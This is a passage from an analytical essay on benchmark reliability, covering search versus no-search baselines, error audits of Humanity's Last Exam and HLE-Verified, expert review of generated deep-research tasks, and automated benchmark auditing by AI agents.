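| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7% | 84.8% | 34.2 | 69% |

GPT has the highest score with search and the smallest gain. The models are much closer together in the last column, and the remaining difference may come from faulty questions. Braintrust found signs of errors in the reference answers. For example, every setup disagreed with the dataset's answer to a question about seats in a Dutch election. If 10% of the questions had wrong reference answers that no model matched, the highest possible score would be 90%, and the shares would be 88% for GLM and 87% for GPT.

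A developer could also increase the gain by training a model to decline to answer whenever it has no tools. *REDSearcher* had the lowest scores without tools in its own comparison. Its developers interpret this as less reliance on memorized facts, but a smaller or more cautious model would also score low without tools. The prompt for the no-search run should therefore require an answer, and the final score should appear next to the gain.

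Results for individual questions are more useful than either number. Readers can use them to count the questions that a system answers only with search and those it answers only without it, which can't be worked out from the net gain. They can also limit a comparison to questions that none of the compared models answers from memory, and repeat the selection when a new model appears. This provides much of the benefit of discarding the questions that models answer from memory, while keeping those questions available.

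Each condition needs several runs because a single attempt can succeed or fail by luck, as it can when filtering tasks. On a *SearchHorizonBench* question about Leonard Nathan's birthplace, the agent was right in one of four runs without search and in all four with it.

For report-writing tasks, an LLM judge scores the reports written with search and those written without it. A judge that overrates fluent, invented figures will make the gain from search look too small, but this can be corrected because the task stays in the set and someone can grade the reports again. Long reports are expensive, so a builder with several hundred candidate tasks may be able to run only a hundred. The builder could include both tasks that the no-search baseline answered well and tasks it answered badly, and publish which group each task came from.

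## Human and automated audits of benchmarks selected by models

Running a system with and without search shows how much of its score could come from memory, but finding out whether the reference answers are correct requires checking the tasks themselves. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 hard academic questions, is a useful case because frontier models determined which questions people would review, and several teams have since audited the benchmark.

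### Screening and review in Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organized Humanity's Last Exam, and experts from many universities wrote its questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the questions were selected. The peer-reviewed version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), appeared in *Nature*.

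Contributors first had to try their question on several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A question with an exact short answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. On multiple-choice questions, one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. This process works almost the same way as a search-necessity filter, although it was meant to find questions that are hard to answer at all.

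Reviewers with graduate degrees then judged whether the remaining questions were precise, unambiguous, solvable and hard to look up. Each review took three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to verify the full solution because many questions were too specialized. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, limited to questions the models had failed to answer correctly.

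After release, the makers also removed questions that were too easy to find online. Scale Labs describes using search-enabled models from OpenAI and Perplexity to identify them, and replacing some of them with questions from a backup pool. Some of the removed questions might have been worth keeping in a benchmark that tests search.

### The FutureHouse audit and the makers' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflict with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller set of vetted questions.

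Phan and colleagues revised their paper in reply. In their own audit, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, which would be about 385 questions. The figure was about 18% for biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed.

The counting rule may therefore explain much of the gap between 18% and 29%. The two audits also applied different standards. An answer that conflicts with one paper can agree with another, and a panel of experts can accept a wrong answer that nobody looked up. The margin of 3.7 points covers only sampling error, not the choice of counting rule or standard. Both auditors also had an interest in the outcome, since the benchmark's makers would prefer a low error rate and FutureHouse had tested its own agent on these questions.

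### What HLE-Verified changed

*HLE-Verified*, from Alibaba and its Qwen team, covers all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several models tried each question eight times. Internal experts then weighed this evidence and approved an item only if they had positive grounds to think it correct. For items that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models proposed others, and the internal experts chose among them or combined them.

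In the current version, 668 items are unchanged, 1,143 are revised and 689 remain uncertain. The first version, from February 2026, had 641 unchanged items and 1,170 revised ones.

Not all of these revisions affect scores. In 519 of the 1,143 revised items, only the worked solution changed, and graders do not use it. The other 624, a quarter of the exam, have new question text or a new answer, though some of those changes only fix notation. But many of the uncertain items may also be faulty, and if all of them are, the share of faulty items could be as high as 53%.

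One corrected question was about a method in which a small model drafts text and a large one accepts or rejects it. The task was to give the expected acceptance rate when the two models are identical. The stored answer was "less than 1", because different hardware routines produce slightly different numbers, but in theory the rate is exactly 1. A model that gave the textbook answer would have been marked wrong, and the question would then have looked hard enough to pass the screen.

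With the corrections, the seven models tested gained roughly 7 to 10 points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 points on items with a new question text or answer. Their ranking stayed the same. The Qwen model gained slightly less than average, so there is no sign that the Qwen team's corrections favoured its own model.

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the seven models, with 40.4% on the original exam and 48.2% on the corrected one. The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions.

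Wrong answers also limit a model's score on the original exam. If a quarter of the answers were wrong and a model matched none of them, it could score at most 75%. The models in *HLE-Verified* matched between 8% and 20% of the original answers on the corrected items, which would raise the limit to about 80%. A score well above that limit would suggest that fewer than a quarter of the answers are wrong, or that the model had learned or found some of the faulty answers online. Comparing its responses on the 624 items with both the old and the new answers would show which explanation is more likely.

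### Did the model screen cause the errors?

By the earlier arithmetic of label errors, such an exam should have a high error rate. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong stored answer, and no model matched any of them, all 3,500 would pass the screen and make up 27% of the 13,000 that passed. An initial error rate of 3.3% would be enough to produce the 18% that the makers found in biology, chemistry and health. These are rough upper estimates, because some attempts were probably rewordings of the same question, models do match some wrong answers, and reviewers later rejected most of the 13,000.

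The scores in *HLE-Verified* allow a further test. The screen selected sound questions for difficulty but let faulty ones through whether or not they were difficult, so the faulty questions should be easier than the rest once corrected. The last column of the table is calculated from the published scores, assuming that corrected items make up about 26% of the text-only questions.

| Model | Corrected items, before correction | Corrected items, after correction | All other items |
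|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | about 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | about 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 48% | about 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14% | 48% | about 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 47% | about 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 43% | about 24% |

Every model scores higher on the corrected items than on the others, and the weaker models score much higher. One would expect this if many of the faulty questions were ordinary ones that looked hard only because the stored answer was wrong. But the auditors had seen the models' answers before making corrections, so some of the new answers may be biased towards them. The last column also includes the uncertain items, and any wrong stored answers among those would lower its scores.

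Nobody has published an audit of the questions that the models answered correctly, so there is no unfiltered set to compare with. The high error rate could also have come from prizes, which attract people who write quickly and submit often, or from reviews of a few minutes, which will miss most mistakes in a specialized calculation. MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark that did not require models to fail, has errors in 6.49% of its items, according to research cited in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026). Its lower rate fits the idea that the screen caused errors to accumulate, but MMLU's questions are also easier to write and check.

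The screen probably made the other causes worse. When several strong models all give a different answer from the question author's, the author has reason to check it again. In HLE, the same result meant that the question had qualified, possibly for a prize. Most likely, the screen raised the proportion of questions with errors and the short reviews failed to remove them, though how much each contributed is unknown.

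If the organizers kept the rejected questions, they could test whether the screen had concentrated errors in the questions that passed. Experts could check 100 rejected questions and 100 that passed, without knowing which were which. If 5% of the rejected questions and 20% of those that passed had errors, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 9 points, which would be enough to show that the screen had concentrated errors.

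### Near-perfect approval of generated research tasks

The tasks in *From Simple QA to Deep Research*, released in August 2026, did much better with human reviewers. Wang and colleagues began with 1,000 simple questions, such as which law changed the voting age in the United States. GPT-5.5 played three roles in turn. As the Explorer, it searched the web and wrote a report on the question. As the Formalizer, it turned the findings into a graph of research steps, with facts or conclusions that a good answer should contain. As the Challenger, it used leftover findings to write a harder question. The cycle repeated until the graph had stayed the same for two rounds.

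This worked for 963 of the 1,000 questions. To ensure difficulty, the team kept the 500 tasks with the largest graphs, but they found no stable relationship between graph size and the tested models' scores. The run took about a week and cost about $10,000.

Three senior researchers rated a random sample of 100 of the 500 tasks as good, medium or poor on 11 questions. By majority vote, 98 to 100 of the tasks were good on each question, and none was poor on any. The reviewers also judged all 10,695 checkpoints (the individual facts and conclusions used for marking) to be reliable.

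The reviewers agreed almost completely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81. If that covers all 1,100 ratings, they disagreed on only about three. The experts who reviewed DeepResearchEval's tasks agreed barely more than they would by chance. Agreement may be higher here because the new tasks are much better or because the questions were easier to say yes to. The reviewers may also have discussed their ratings, since the paper does not describe them as working independently, as outsiders to the team or as blind to how the tasks were made.

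If a panel finds no poor tasks in a random sample of 100 kept tasks, it would probably rate at most about 3% of all the kept tasks as poor, which rules out a set made up largely of obviously bad tasks.

It doesn't rule out flaws that the panel can't see. Suppose that 10 of 100 tasks have a serious flaw. A panel that notices half of such flaws would almost certainly find at least one, but if it notices only one in 20, it would find none about 60% of the time. Later audits found faults in many of the questions that the HLE reviewers had approved. The reviewers of the research tasks spent far longer, 182 hours in total, but that is only about a minute per checkpoint, even if only one person checked each one and the reviewers did nothing else. A minute is enough to confirm a date in a source that is already open, but seldom enough to look for evidence against a conclusion.

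The review form also had no question about whether a model could do the task from memory. Reviewers judged 98 of the 100 tasks hard enough, meaning that they required "evidence collection and rigorous analysis". Yet the models tested could earn most of their marks without collecting any evidence. On the most detailed wording of the tasks, ten models averaged 0.68 out of 1 with search and 0.53 without it. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score fell only from 0.74 to 0.67 without search.

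When their tools were removed, the ten models kept 78% of their scores on average. Wang and colleagues conclude from the drop that the tasks contain obscure information that models rarely learn in training. Some of the checkpoints surely do, but the models already knew or could work out most of what earns credit under the rubric. Expert approval therefore can't replace a no-search baseline.

As with DeepResearchEval, the approval rate also cannot show whether the selection improved the set, because the reviewers saw none of the 463 finished tasks that the team dropped for having smaller graphs.

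### Audits by AI agents

Spending 182 hours to review 100 tasks is too expensive for most benchmark builders, which makes automated auditing attractive. In May 2026, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used Claude agents to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. One agent collects each task's files, including instructions, reference answers and grading code, and another inspects them for problems with the instructions, the software environment or the grading. The second agent rates each problem as major or minor, cites the files that support its claim and suggests a fix. It can also read records of other agents' earlier attempts at the task.

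The auditor found a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major problems was 13.2% in mathematics, 17.1% in retrieval and about 42% in medicine and safety. In safety, about half of the problems concerned grading, such as unreliable LLM judges. Benchmarks can therefore have high error rates without a screen that selects questions models fail, which is another reason not to attribute all of HLE's errors to its screen.

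The team compared the auditor's findings with faults that people had identified independently, and had people review samples of the findings. The figures in brackets include partial matches.

| Test | Findings that people confirmed | Known faults that the auditor found |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2, against the maintainers' own fixes | 58% (71%) | 67% (81%) |
| BixBench, against an expert list | 50% (71%) | 63% (79%) |
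| ScienceAgentBench, against an expert list | 41% (52%) | 83% (92%) |
| Major problems in 12 leading benchmarks | 73% (91%) | not measured |
| SWE-bench Verified, using records of attempts | 92% (96%) | not measured |

The percentages of confirmed findings in the first three rows are probably too low, because the lists of known faults are incomplete. For example, the team checked 11 findings on Terminal-Bench 2 tasks that the maintainers had not fixed, and eight were fully correct. The auditor is useful for deciding which tasks people should read first. It is less suitable for deleting tasks on its own, because about a quarter of its major findings in the leading benchmarks were wrong by the strict standard.

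The samples of findings in the last two rows have a weakness similar to that of reviewing only the kept tasks. People checked only the problems that the auditor had reported, so these samples can't show how many it missed. Each finding also came with an argument that the task was faulty, but no argument that it was sound. The judge in DeepResearchEval received similarly one-sided input, since each task came with a note arguing that it needed research.

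The auditor may also share the biases of other LLM judges. All the main results come from one model, Claude Opus 4.7, and the team did not test whether it flags sound tasks that Claude models often fail. Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. Some of that rise is justified, because no agent should lose points on a broken task. But scores also rose in Tang and Qu's grammar study, where the model filter deleted sound items that models often got wrong.

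The risk is greater when the auditor reads records of attempts, because the records show which tasks the agents failed. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues report a statistical test intended to show that these failures do not drive the auditor's additional findings. A more direct test would have people identify sound tasks and then compare how hard the ones the auditor flagged and the ones it didn't are for other models, as Tang and Qu did with sentences. Repeating the audit with a model from another family would also help. Even with the same model, an auditor given only the task files flagged 53% of the major problems found when it could also read the attempts, so the result depends considerably on what the auditor is given.

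### What a sound audit needs

Reviewers should not know whether the filter kept a task, what the filter model answered or why it objected. If a task has a reference answer, they should work out their own before seeing it, because a plausible solution is easy to accept. They need enough time to look for contrary evidence, and the rule for settling disagreements should be fixed in advance. In HLE's own audit, the same reviews gave 18% or 25% depending on that rule.

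The sample must also include discarded tasks, mixed in with the kept ones, or the audit cannot show what the filter contributed.

Reviewers should also be independent of the filter. People who built the pipeline know what it was supposed to produce and may read a vague task in the intended way. Outside experts can lose their independence if they check answers with a chatbot from the filter model's family, because it may repeat the filter's mistakes. Models can still help find sources, as long as a person reads them and decides.

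Auditors should also measure how many defects their method misses. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, did this for a program that checks whether the simulated tools in agent benchmarks work as described. They planted defects in the tools and ran the checker on them. None of its 25 flags was a false alarm, but it missed most of the planted defects, which a count of false alarms alone would not have shown. They also chose 12 more tools before auditing any of them, so that they could not pick the ones most likely to yield a result. They found one new defect in these tools.

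The same approach would suit generated research tasks. For the GPT-5.5 benchmark, outside reviewers could receive 50 tasks that were kept, 50 that were dropped because their graphs were smaller, and 20 with planted errors. A planted error could be a wrong date in a checkpoint or a question that a single encyclopedia article fully answers. At the pace of the original review, this would take about 220 hours instead of 182.
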